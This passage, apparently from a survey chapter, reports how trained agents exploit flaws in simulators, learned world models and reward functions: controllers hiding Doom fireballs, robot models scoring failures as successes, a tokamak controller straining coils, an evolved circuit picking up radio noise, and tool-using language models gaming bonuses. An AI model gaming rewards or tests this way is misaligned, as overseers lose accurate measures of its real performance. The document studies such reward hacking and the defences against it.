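The RL agents learned to go through the faulty wall, but the scripted agent walked around it because its map didn't include the shortcut. In the level with the traps, the researchers marked where agents were when they ran out of time, and the marks clearly showed where all five traps were.

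Training was fairly quick. In a level of the first type, the agents needed about 88 million frames to reach 80% of the maximum reward. Five computers handled about 10,000 decisions per second, each repeated for three frames, which the researchers compare to the output of 3,000 human players. At that speed, 88 million frames take at most two and a half hours. Levels that required climbing and jumping took about 300 million frames, or 342 million if they also included moving platforms.

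Some faults are easier to find early in training. At first, the agents spread out over most of the level, but later they settle on a nearly optimal path to the goals. The missing collision mesh was easy to find because it opened a shortcut that agents were rewarded for taking. Agents would probably find a similar hole in a wall far from any goal only during their early wandering. They also have a reason to avoid traps they have already found, so testers need to record failures during training instead of only watching the finished agent.

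These faults were planted in small levels, which made them much easier to find than unknown bugs in a full game. A person still had to identify them from the maps of the agents' movements. Bergdahl and colleagues recommend using RL alongside scripts, mainly for small, well-defined parts of a game. Scripts have the advantage of behaving the same way each time, but they often need rewriting when the game changes, whereas a learning agent can usually be retrained with little or no change to its set-up.

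## Agents trained inside a learned model of a game

People wrote the rules of every game described so far. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) instead trained an agent in a copy of the shooting game Doom that a neural network had learned from recordings. Such a network, called a *world model*, predicts what happens next in an environment, so it can replace that environment during training. In early experiments, the agent found a way to survive that worked only in the copy.

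### Three networks and a Doom level

In the level, Take Cover, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs that the agent has to dodge. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The level counts as solved when an agent averages more than 750 steps over 100 games.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random, and trained two networks on the recordings. A compression network learned to reduce each picture to 64 numbers from which it could roughly redraw the picture. A prediction network used those numbers, the agent's action and its own *hidden state* (a running memory of the game so far) to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent was about to die.

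The third network, the controller, chose the actions. It had only 1,088 weights, compared with 1.7 million in the prediction network, and just multiplied each input by a weight and added up the results. An evolution strategy adjusted the weights to make the controller survive as long as possible in the predicted game. The controller played the real Doom only after training.

The predicted game imitated the real one fairly well. Walls stopped the agent, and several fireballs could follow their courses at once, although the number of monsters was sometimes wrong. According to *world models experiments* (2018), Ha's notes on reproducing the work, the whole experiment takes less than 24 hours on one graphics processor and a 64-core computer.

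### Fireballs that went out

In some predicted games, the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing. In others, its movements made a fireball disappear after it began to form. No player action has this effect in the real level.

Unlike a human player, who sees only the screen, the controller could read the prediction network's hidden state, which is the working memory the network uses to generate the game. Of the controller's 1,088 weights, 64 apply to the compressed picture and 1,024 to the hidden state. Every action also feeds back into that state, so the controller could learn which movements push it towards values that produce no fireballs.

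Reading the model's hidden state does no harm if the agent trains in the real environment. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller in a real car-racing game, and its average score rose from 632 to 906 when it could use the hidden state as well as the picture. The real game computed the score, so the model's prediction errors could not raise it.

The other cause was missing data. A random player survives for about 210 steps, or six seconds, so the recordings probably contained few long games and little sustained, deliberate movement. A neural network produces a prediction for any input, but the prediction can easily be wrong when the input is unlike anything in its training data. Some errors kill the agent unfairly and others save it. Evolution discards controllers that run into the harmful errors and keeps those that run into the helpful ones, so the surviving controllers benefit even from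 errors that are harmless on average.

### Making the predictions more random

The prediction network does not give a single next state. It gives several possibilities with a probability for each, and the program picks one at random. Ha and Schmidhuber made the exploit harder by changing a setting called the *temperature*, τ, which controls how random this choice is. In the usual form, a possibility with probability *w* gets a new probability proportional to

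w^(1/τ)

If the network gives a 10% chance that a monster fires, a temperature of τ = 1 leaves that chance unchanged. Lowering τ to 0.5 reduces it to about 1%, and lowering τ to 0.1 reduces it to about 3 in 10 billion. Raising τ to 1.15 increases it to 13%. A higher temperature also scatters the predicted positions more widely, so fireballs fly less predictably.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in 100 games of the real level. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the standard deviation:

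| Temperature | Score in the predicted game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier agent | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survive almost to the time limit in the predicted game without needing a trick, but do no better than a random player in the real game. At τ = 0.1 the monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, so nearly every controller gets a perfect score and evolution has nothing to select for. At τ = 1 the monsters do fire, and the fireball trick, which depends on how the agent moves, may explain part of the gap between predicted and real scores.

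At τ = 1.15 the controller does better in the real game than in training because the predicted game is harder. In the predicted game, fireballs swerve and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. This much noise will often break a trick that needs an exact series of hidden states, but ordinary dodging still works. At τ = 1.3 the predicted game is so hard that the controller learns less. It averages just over 750 in the real game, though its results vary much less from game to game.

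The predicted score falls with every increase in temperature, but the real score peaks at 1.15. A researcher who chose a controller by its predicted score would have picked one of the two that performed worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore had to test controllers in the real game to find the best temperature.

### Why nobody can patch the fireballs

A fault in a hand-written physics engine is usually in a specific part of the code, such as the constant in PhysX that sent cans flying out of baskets. In the learned model of Doom, the rule that a fireball keeps flying is spread over 1.7 million weights rather than written in a line of code, and it holds only where the recordings gave the network enough examples. Raising the temperature made the gaps harder for the agent to exploit but did not remove them.

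Ha and Schmidhuber describe a loop for filling the gaps in the learned model with new data. The current controller plays the real game, the prediction network trains on the new recordings, and the controller then trains again in the improved model. They needed only one round for Doom, but expected harder games to need several, since an agent may have to become skilled before it can reach some parts of a game.

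A larger model with more data would have fewer gaps, but a proof suggests that some would remain. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the wrong order. With J for a policy's expected total reward, this means that some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

For large sets of policies, such as all those that can vary their behaviour over time, the proof shows that a model must reverse the order of some policies unless it ranks them all correctly or gives them all the same score. A model that scores only some unequal policies as equal therefore also reverses the order of others. The Doom copy at τ = 0.1 came close to giving every policy the same score.

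The proof shows that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the mistake will be large. For cases where differences below a chosen size don't matter, the paper also derives a "safe horizon", a prediction length within which no reversal larger than that size can occur.

### How often robot simulators predict false success

World models have since grown into large video generators. A Minecraft agent trains inside one of them, Dreamer 4, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). Much of the recent work on world models' errors comes from robotics, where practice on real machines is slow and can cause damage. The robot policies are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

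Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether released models can recognise failure in *World Models Dream of Success*. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by opening the gripper too early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. On one set of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, a released model gave 79% of 484 confirmed failures a success score above 0.5. Its average score for successful actions was only 0.002 higher than for failed ones, so its predictions hardly depended on whether the actions worked.

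A low rate of false success can also be misleading. On another LIBERO set, the same model scored only 2.5% of failures above 0.5, but it also scored only 0.3% of successes above 0.5.

Other studies compare a policy's predicted success rate with its true one. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline predictions followed the line y = 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the true rate. This error favours bad policies, since one that always fails would appear to succeed about 9% of the time, while one that always succeeds would get roughly the right score. *DreamTrue*'s model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *PiL-World* (2026), which also trained on failed attempts, reports reducing its baseline's error from 63.2% to 12.0%.

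These figures describe errors on policies that had not trained against the model, and training against it can make the errors much larger. If a model labels one failure in eight as a success, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time will appear to succeed 30% of the time. If training finds the mislabeled failures and the policy repeats only those, apparent success can approach 100% while real success drops to zero.

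The most direct measure of exploitation is the gap between predicted and real success as training goes on. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) plotted both for robot policies and found that predicted success could keep rising while real success lagged behind. *Dream-MPC* (2026), however, found only small differences between predicted and actual reward on a task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing upright. Its method plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step, which probably leaves little room for errors to build up.

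### Penalties for uncertainty

A policy can't exploit a gap if it loses reward for going there. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a model of a four-legged robot with five separate prediction heads. The heads tend to agree where there is plenty of data and to disagree where there is little, so the variance *u* between their predictions serves as a warning. The policy's reward becomes

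r − λu

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.5 or less, the policy collected high rewards in the model, but in the test environment the robot collided with things or could not walk at all. With λ at 2 or more, it mostly stood still, since standing is very predictable. At λ = 1 it learned to walk well in both. Li and colleagues also trained a policy from about one hour of recordings of the real robot, without any physics simulator, and it worked on the machine.

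The right value lies in a fairly narrow range and may differ by task. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated the experiment and again found that a larger λ narrowed the gap between predicted and tested reward. It also tried a model whose predictions stayed coherent for 160 steps, compared with 32 for the usual model, but this made no clear difference to the policies.

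*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward by 1 − αH instead of subtracting from it, where *H* is a separate network's score for how unreliable a piece of predicted video looks. With this training, average success on three LIBERO sets rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR that used no fresh data. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the original policy, but these differences are too small to be conclusive. The best α was 0.3 on two of the LIBERO sets and 1 on the third, where errors built up more severely.

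### Short predictions and fresh data

Errors accumulate because the model builds each prediction on its previous one. If every step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 10-step prediction contains an error about 10% of the time and a 100-step prediction 63% of the time. WoVR therefore starts some of its predicted attempts from recorded moments just before the policy tends to fail, instead of from the beginning of the task. Once during training, it also records the improved policy in the actual environment and retrains the model on those recordings.

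Jiang and colleagues tested both measures on two LIBERO sets:

| Recordings used to train the model | Starts near critical moments | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training in the model) | – | 50.0% |
| 1,500 of the original policy | yes | 75.8% |
| 2,500 of the original policy | yes | 77.5% |
| 1,500 of the original policy, 1,000 of the improved one | no | 79.7% |
| 1,500 of the original policy, 1,000 of the improved one | yes | 82.5% |

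Adding a thousand recordings of the improved policy gained 6.7 points, because that policy visits new situations, where the model needs data. Another thousand recordings of the old policy gained only 1.7. Starting near critical moments added 2.8 points. On a real Franka robot arm, the full method raised average success on three tasks from 51% to 80%.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from fresh data in *World-VLA-Loop*. They also trained their model on near-misses, such as a gripper closing just beside a cup, and its predicted videos matched the true outcome in 88.5% of tests. One round of training the policy in the model improved success on two real-robot tasks by 23 and 13 percentage points. They then retrained the model on the new policy's attempts, and a second round of policy training added 13 points on each task.

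Shorter predictions matter most in long tasks. In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divided the task of packaging a phone into four stages and trained each from its own recorded starting points, which raised success from 30% to 75%. They also found that jerky exploration made the model's predictions worse, so they smoothed the random variation in the robot's movements. Random actions can make a model easier to exploit by leading the agent into situations the model has no data for, whereas randomness in the model's own predictions made exploitation harder in Doom.

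### Repairing the model itself

Xu and colleagues retrained their models on the altered demonstrations, including those that still succeeded. The share of confirmed failures with a high success score fell from 80% to between 30% and 43% in four training runs. In the run that reached 30%, false alarms on successful actions rose from 31% to 38%.

With equal numbers of failures, altered demonstrations taught the model to separate success from failure much better than new failures by the policy did, with an average difference in score of 0.124 versus 0.014. A model that sees only one action in each situation can learn the outcome without learning that a different action would have changed it. These results don't contradict WoVR's, because Jiang and colleagues measured how well the policy performed. Xu and colleagues' repaired model predicted failure better, but the robot's success rate did not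 improve.

People can also spot impossible predictions without knowing how to do the task. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which one predicted path reaches the goal in three steps by cutting through a wall and another takes seven steps around it. A judge asked which path performs better may prefer the short one, which would reinforce the exploit, but a judge asked which is more realistic will reject it.

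RENEW trains the model on such judgements and concentrates them where the model's predictions are most uncertain. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 judgements raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%. Spreading the judgements evenly gave 93.2%, and in the puzzle game Sokoban it made the model worse, because retraining damaged predictions that had been right. In these experiments, a program that knew the true rules made the judgements in place of humans. The experiments measured the accuracy of the predictions but did not test whether an agent could still find a way through the walls.

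## Real machines: tokamak coils, an evolved radio and robots trained in simulation

A policy that relies on an error in a simulator or a learned model loses its advantage on a real machine, which doesn't have that error. If the policy instead uses equipment in an unplanned way that physics allows, the behavior still works there, but it can cause damage. In a fusion experiment in Lausanne, a controller developed with DeepMind held a plasma steady using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, and the physicists asked the team not to do it again.

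### Holding a plasma with 19 coils

A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have broken up into charged particles. Physicists hope to get energy from fusion in these plasmas. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it keep its heat but also makes it unstable, so once it starts to drift up or down, it moves faster and faster.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained controllers for TCV, a research tokamak with a chamber 1.5 metres high. In their most stretched plasma, the instability had a growth rate of 1.4 kilohertz, so an uncorrected drift would become about 2.7 times as large every 0.7 milliseconds. The controller adjusted the coils 10,000 times per second, or about seven times in that interval.

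Engineers usually first choose which combination of coils will control each quantity, such as the plasma's height or its electric current, and then tune a separate controller for each, as Tracey (2023) explains in *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Degrave and colleagues instead used one neural network. At each step it receives 92 magnetic and electrical measurements, along with the experiment's targets, and sets the voltages of all 19 coils.

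The network trained in a simulator because training on the tokamak itself was impractical. The simulator computes the currents in the coils and the metal walls, and works out the plasma's shape from the balance between magnetic force and pressure. Felici (2022), in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes that a few seconds of plasma typically take hours to simulate. The team therefore ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel, usually for one to three days. The reward measured how closely the plasma's position, current and shape matched their targets.

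To guard against errors in the simulator, Degrave and colleagues used penalties and ended episodes early to keep the controller away from conditions they knew the simulator represented poorly. They also varied the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current profile between episodes, within ranges taken from earlier experiments. Varying a simulator's settings in this way is called *domain randomisation*.

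As another precaution, the team discouraged currents near zero during training, because TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero when a coil's current changes direction and the controller asks for too little voltage. The controller learned to raise the voltage when it reversed a current.

The finished network ran on TCV without further tuning. A conventional controller created the plasma, and then the network took over. In the main demonstration, which lasted about 0.9 seconds, the plasma's outline had a typical error of 0.75 centimetres, within the team's goal of 2 centimetres.

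### What the paper says and what the interview says

Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's lead researchers, described the misused coils in a 2023 interview that Dharna and colleagues quote. He recalled that a controller stabilised the plasma with coils "not meant to keep the plasma stable". The physicists had not expected this to work at all. Engineers would have avoided using those coils because doing so put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team not to use it in further experiments, because they feared it would eventually break something.

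Dharna and colleagues add, without quoting Riedmiller, that the team removed the coils from the action space and retrained the controller, which then held the plasma without the strain.

The paper mentions neither the strain nor the physicists' request, but it reports two milder surprises. Existing systems usually keep the *ohmic* coils, which drive the plasma's current, strictly separate from the coils that shape and position the plasma. The learned controller used a varying mixture of both to keep the current going. When the reward covered only the plasma's position and current, not its shape, the controller made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability and made the plasma easier to hold in place.

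The interview is hard to match to particular experiments in the paper, which describes networks that control all 19 coils. The one exception is an experiment with two separate plasmas in the chamber, for which the team disconnected a single fast-acting coil because these plasmas didn't seem to need its field. The removal of coils that Dharna and colleagues describe may therefore come from runs that the team never published.

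Riedmiller worked on the project, so the outline of his story is probably reliable. The evidence for the retraining is weaker, and none of these accounts identifies the coils.

### Taking an actuator away

During training, the policy picks each coil's voltage at random around its current best guess, so it tries every coil in many situations, and the algorithm reinforces whatever keeps the plasma on target. In a conventional design, an engineer first decides what each coil is for and can leave out a coil that would strain the machine. The team trained the controller without this step and put nothing in its place. Felici lists 18 components that the team could combine into a reward, and none measures mechanical strain.

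The designers could have penalized strain in the reward or ended an episode when strain became too high. This may have been practical, since Felici says the simulator can monitor limits on coil forces. But someone would have had to work out how much force the structure can take, and perhaps how much damage many small, rapid changes do over time.

Removing the coils from the action space takes much less knowledge. The designers need to know which coils are dangerous in this role, but they don't have to describe the harmful pattern or put a number on the damage. Removing the coils also prevents any other harmful use of them that the controller might have found later.

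The drawback is that it also prevents harmless uses. This probably mattered little on TCV because, as Degrave and colleagues point out, different combinations of coil voltages can produce the same plasma. It would have mattered much more in hide-and-seek. Removing the grab command would have stopped box surfing, but players would also have lost their normal way of dragging boxes and ramps.

Removal also works only after somebody notices the problem. Degrave and colleagues warn that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid a sudden collapse of the plasma, even though the training penalises it. For tokamaks that cannot tolerate such collapses, they recommend a separate protection system, such as a simpler controller that can take over.

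### A radio instead of an oscillator

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search that used radio waves from nearby computers. Unlike the tokamak's coils, the radio waves were not something the designers had supplied.

Layzell wanted a circuit that oscillates 25,000 times per second without capacitors. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the timing, but large ones are difficult to fit on a chip. He built a board with ten transistors that a computer could rewire by opening and closing electronic switches. An evolutionary search varied the switch settings and tested each candidate on the board rather than in a simulator.

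The program waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle and then took 20 readings, one every 100 microseconds. From these it computed

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here *a* is the average strength of the output and *f* its average frequency. The ratio of the lowest reading, f_min, to the highest, f_max, rewards a steady frequency. The constant *k* makes the second part worth 3 points when the frequency is perfect. Below 60 hertz only *a* counted, because Layzell wanted to be sure the equipment was detecting oscillation and not the 50-hertz hum of the British mains.

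The *a* in this formula is the reward for any signal, even noise. The search had needed this reward to get started, but the reward favoured amplifiers. Some of these amplifiers picked up radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and the signals were steady enough during the readings to earn a good score.

The 20 readings covered just 2 milliseconds, enough time for 50 cycles at 25,000 hertz. When the researchers connected an oscilloscope, which shows a signal continuously, they saw a weak output whose frequency changed rapidly.

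The evolved receiver used the metal tracks of the circuit board as its aerial. The tracks led to an open switch, which let almost no current through, so the circuit could respond to very faint signals. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody held a hand close to the board. It stayed high while they remained there, but fell if they were electrically connected to earth.

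The radios would have failed a stricter test. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, which Bird and Layzell defined as circuits with an output of at least 100 millivolts and a frequency within 1% of the target. The radios reached only 10 to 50 millivolts. They would probably also have failed if the readings had been spread over a full second, but 1,000 tests would then have taken about 17 minutes instead of 8 seconds. A circuit that picked up a steady transmission at the right frequency could pass even a long test. The researchers would have had to shield the board or test it somewhere else to rule that out.

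### Physical effects that nobody modelled

Other circuits on Layzell's board also depended on their surroundings. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed to ground through it. Some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors in a typical oscillator with others of the same type changed its frequency by as much as 30%.

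The researchers also simulated the oscillators, including the stray capacitance they expected in the board, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced the radio either, because its programmers have to specify in advance what can affect the circuit. Few programmers simulating ten transistors would include a nearby computer. Simulations can still produce many surprises, as hide-and-seek did, but these come from the program's rules and errors. On a real board, the search can also use physical effects that the designers never considered.

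Bird and Layzell presented the radio as both a failed oscillator and a rare device that had built its own sensor. They knew of only one earlier case. In 1958, the British researcher Gordon Pask grew threads of iron in a chemical solution and increased the current whenever the system responded as he wanted. After about half a day, the system could tell a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one, although he had not designed any part of it to detect sound.

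The radio depended on real physics but was still unreliable. It would presumably have stopped working if somebody had switched off the computers or moved the board to another building.

### Why simulator tricks fail on hardware

Walking robots usually learn in simulation, because learning takes tens of millions of interactions with the environment. On a real two-legged robot, this would take months of continuous operation and cause a lot of wear and many falls, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025).

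Suppose a simulated walking robot learns to lift its foot using the same faulty push from the floor that moved Cheney's soft robots. A real floor gives no such push, so the foot leaves the ground late or not at all. The robot is then in a position it never encountered in training, and its next commands, which suit a body already in the air, are likely to make it fall.

Tricks that depend on fast movement are also more sensitive to delays. Differences in how motors respond and delays in communication are the main reasons simulated skills fail on legged robots, according to *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026). If a robot shakes a joint 25 times per second to gain speed, each shake takes 40 milliseconds, so a 10-millisecond delay makes every push a quarter of a cycle late. A push in time with the movement adds energy, but one that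 is a quarter of a cycle late removes as much as it adds. For an ordinary stride that takes a second, the same delay is only 1% of a cycle and hardly matters.

### How domain randomisation makes tricks unprofitable

With domain randomisation, a program draws a new set of simulator settings ξ for each episode, and training aims at the highest average over all of them:

J(π) = E[ J_ξ(π) ]

J_ξ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under the settings ξ. Suppose ordinary walking earns 100 points at any friction, while a trick earns 150 points in a narrow band that covers a tenth of the friction range and 40 points elsewhere. If training uses a single friction value inside that band, the trick earns 50 points more than walking. If training covers the whole range evenly, the trick averages only 51 points, so the algorithm will favour ordinary walking.

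*Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) varies the coefficient of static friction widely, from 0.3 to 1.6, and delays commands by up to 10 milliseconds. It also pushes the robot every two to three seconds and shifts the centre of mass of its torso.

Degrave and colleagues hid the settings from the policy, which helps because a policy that could identify the current settings might use a trick only where it works. A policy with a memory could still infer them from recent events. Degrave and colleagues suggest adding a memory to improve accuracy, but warn that such a policy might become too specialised in the simulator's behaviour.

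Randomisation doesn't help against an error present at every setting. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes a simulated robot gripper whose pads had a friction coefficient of 100, a value taken from an earlier project. With that much friction, a finger pressing with a force equal to the weight of one apple could hold up 100 apples. Objects froze between the pads even when the grip was physically implausible, which contributed substantially to the gap between simulation and reality.

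Lowering the friction removed these grasps, but when it was too low, policies trained from scratch learned nothing. The researchers tried four values from 0.5 to 2 to find the lowest that still allowed learning, and settled on 2. The unrealistic friction had probably also helped new policies get the early successes they need to learn.

### Results from simulated and real robots

The gap between simulation and reality depends on the robot and the task. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested several policies for a robot arm in both. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. When tests were matched in pairs, the policy succeeded only in simulation in 57 pairs and only on the real arm in 10.

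Much of this gap may come from ordinary inaccuracies in the simulator rather than learned exploits. One policy put an object in a bin in 9 of 9 simulated attempts but only 3 of 9 real ones, and the real bin was much lighter and easier to knock out of place. *SO-101 Bench* concludes that simulated scores are too high but still show which policies are better. That may not hold for policies tested in the simulator they trained in. In the learned copy of Doom, the controllers with the highest predicted scores did worst in the real game.

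Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, tested domain randomisation on a four-legged robot. They trained two walking policies in simulation for about 11 minutes each on one graphics card. The simulation varied the robot's own properties, such as its mass, for both policies. It kept the friction coefficient between the feet and the floor at 1.0 for one policy and varied it between 0.6 and 1.0 for the other.

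On a wet vinyl sheet, the real robot fell in 3 of 10 trials with the fixed-friction policy and in none with the other policy. Ten trials are too few to be sure of the difference. On carpet, the two policies performed about the same, as one would expect if fixed friction hurts performance mainly where the real floor differs from the simulated one.

The results were clearer when the robot walked across the side of a slope. A policy trained without randomisation, and only on flat ground, fell in 9 of 10 trials, although it had walked well on a flat surface in the same building. The policy trained with varied friction fell in some trials. Naik and colleagues trained another policy on slopes of up to 20 degrees, and the robot then either crossed the slope or stopped halfway and stood there.

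The robot had been instructed to keep walking, but it stopped, which nobody had planned. Naik and colleagues suggest that it may have learned in simulation to avoid the penalty for falling by standing still. If so, this solution worked on the real slope because it did not depend on any error in the simulated physics.

More randomisation would not necessarily remove such a habit, because standing still can be safe at many levels of friction and on many slopes. Varying the plasma's pressure and resistance would not have discouraged the tokamak controller from using the wrong coils either, as long as those coils held the plasma under all those conditions. Testing on the real machine can rule out behaviour that doesn't work there, but people have to look beyond the score to find unwanted behaviour that does. The physicists did this when they recognised the strain on the tokamak, as did Bird and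 Layzell when they connected an oscilloscope.

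## Language-model agents trained with software tools

The tokamak controller controlled 19 coils, and a hide-and-seek player had three types of action. A language model that can run code gets only one new command, running a program, but that program can do almost anything, such as calculate a sum, search a folder or change other files. The model can also predict what most programs will do before it runs them, because it was trained on huge amounts of code and writing about code.

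A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it writes a marker that opens a tool call, the software around it waits for the model to finish its code, runs the code and adds the output to the text, and the model then continues writing. In reinforcement learning terms, an episode is one attempt at a question, and the policy is the probability the network assigns to each possible next token. The training update covers only the tokens the model wrote, since the program's output doesn't come from the policy.

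A language model's prior knowledge makes exploration much easier. A program that typed random keyboard characters would produce the 12-character command `print(17*23)` about once in 5 × 10²³ attempts. If a language model writes a line like this in one answer out of a hundred before any RL, the policy gradient has examples to reinforce in the first batch.

### Learning to calculate with code

*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) tests whether a model will start using Python to solve math problems when its training includes no examples of tool use and rewards only correct final answers. The starting model is a *base* version of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A base model has been trained only to predict text. The model attempts each problem 16 times and can run code up to a fixed number of times per attempt.

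After training, the version with 7 billion parameters ran code in 89% of its answers. It averaged 52.3% on three sets of mathematics problems, compared with 39.1% for SimpleRL-Zero, a model of the same size that had RL without tools. Two of the three sets contain only 30 problems each, so a single problem changes those scores by more than three points. A wider comparison over seven sets shows a clear gain for the smaller models and not much for the largest:

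| Parameters | No code | Up to 2 runs of code | Up to 4 runs of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10.6% | 10.3% | 16.3% |
| 7 billion | 22.3% | 29.6% | 32.1% |
| 32 billion | 35.9% | 34.2% | 38.2% |

The table combines runs with different training data and algorithms, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The share of answers with code fell before it rose, probably because early programs often failed. Suppose a model solves 40% of problems without code. With code, it solves 80% when the program works and none when it doesn't. Using code then helps only if the programs work more than half the time. A model whose programs usually fail will learn to write fewer of them, and the trend reverses only if its programs improve enough before it stops writing them.

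The models also settled on running code just once per answer, even when the limit was higher. They did so in more than 90% of the correct answers that used code.

*Agent RL Scaling Law* calls this tool use spontaneous, which is fair in the sense that nobody demonstrated it. But the marker that triggered the code was the usual way to open a block of Python in formatted text, which a model trained on web pages has seen many times. The model would probably have written it now and then without RL. Training with the tool still made a difference. A 7-billion-parameter model that trained without code and got access to it only in the test hardly used it and averaged 22.7% on the seven sets, while one that had trained with code averaged 31.0%.

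### Image tools that fall out of use

With images, the same kind of reward can have the opposite effect. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) started with a model that had already learned to zoom in on parts of a picture. They trained it with RL on 1,200 questions about how objects are arranged in space, such as which of two things is higher up. The model used zoom in about 20% of its attempts early in training but only about 2% by step 80, while its accuracy on a separate test rose to 59.2%.

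Zooming makes an attempt longer and adds steps that can go wrong. Kim and colleagues did not count attempts that ran out of turns as failures, but tool use still collapsed. When they banned zooming from the start, accuracy reached only 58.1%, 1.1 points lower than when it was allowed. They interpret this as evidence that the tool works like scaffolding, helping the model learn even though it later answers without zooming. The evidence is weak, since two runs of the same training could differ by as much. Rewarding the model for zooming kept tool use high but barely improved accuracy. Encouraging more varied attempts produced the best results, though zooming declined in that run too.

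*ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse in a model with a larger set of tools, including a text reader and an object detector. When the model was rewarded only for its final answer, its tool calls fell to zero while the reward kept rising.

In another experiment, the model received a flat bonus for every correct answer that involved a tool. It then made more calls that achieved nothing, such as redisplaying the picture unchanged or rotating it for no reason, and its average accuracy dropped. The bonus was flawed because a pointless call followed by a correct answer earned as much as a useful one.

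To avoid both problems, Mao and colleagues measured in advance which questions tools help with. The model answered each question 16 times without tools. If at most half of the answers were right, it answered eight more times with tools available. During RL, the bonus applied only to questions whose correct answers came mainly from attempts that used a tool. Together with better examples before RL, this raised accuracy on V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, from 77.5% to 85.9%.

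### A familiar tool and an unfamiliar one

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, compared Qwen2.5-VL, which had never trained with a crop-and-zoom tool, with Qwen3-VL, which had. They trained both models with RL on about 15,000 questions about pictures, again rewarding only the final answer. They saved 21 versions of each model during training and tested every version with and without the tool.

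They broke down the tool's effect at each stage like this:

accuracy with tool − accuracy without tool = share of questions fixed − share of questions spoiled

A question counts as fixed if the model gets it wrong without the tool and right with it, and as spoiled if the reverse happens. The tool's description in the instructions can distract the model and spoil an answer even if the model never calls the tool. When Ma and colleagues included the description but blocked all calls, accuracy fell by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL, though the block itself may explain part of the drop.

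Most of what the models learned had little to do with the tool. Changes in the tool's effect made up 30% of the total change for the model that was new to it and 22% for the experienced one. The rest of the change was the same with or without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL's unaided accuracy was 64.4% after RL without any tool, close to the 63.6% it reached after RL with the tool.

The models mainly learned to use the zoom tool without spoiling answers they would have got right unaided. In Qwen2.5-VL, the share of questions fixed by zooming rose early and then levelled off. In Qwen3-VL it declined, partly because the model now solved more questions unaided and had fewer left to fix. On three of the tests, there were 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL had failed without the tool from the beginning and still got wrong with it at the end of training. It didn't zoom in on 271 of them. The researchers checked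 100 of those 271 and judged that it should have zoomed in on 82. It did zoom in on the other 99 questions, but picked the wrong part of the picture in 52 of them.

Rewarding the final answer increases tool use when the tool supplies correct answers that the model can't reliably reach alone, such as the result of a long calculation. Tool use can fall to zero when a second look adds little or often goes wrong. These experiments fit Mao and colleagues' view that RL could in principle discover new behaviour but in practice mostly sharpens behaviour learned in earlier training. They don't fully test that view, because even the inexperienced Qwen2.5-VL could read a description of the zoom tool before using it, whereas the hide-and-seek agents had to learn what a ramp does by trial and error.

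### Passing the tests without doing the task

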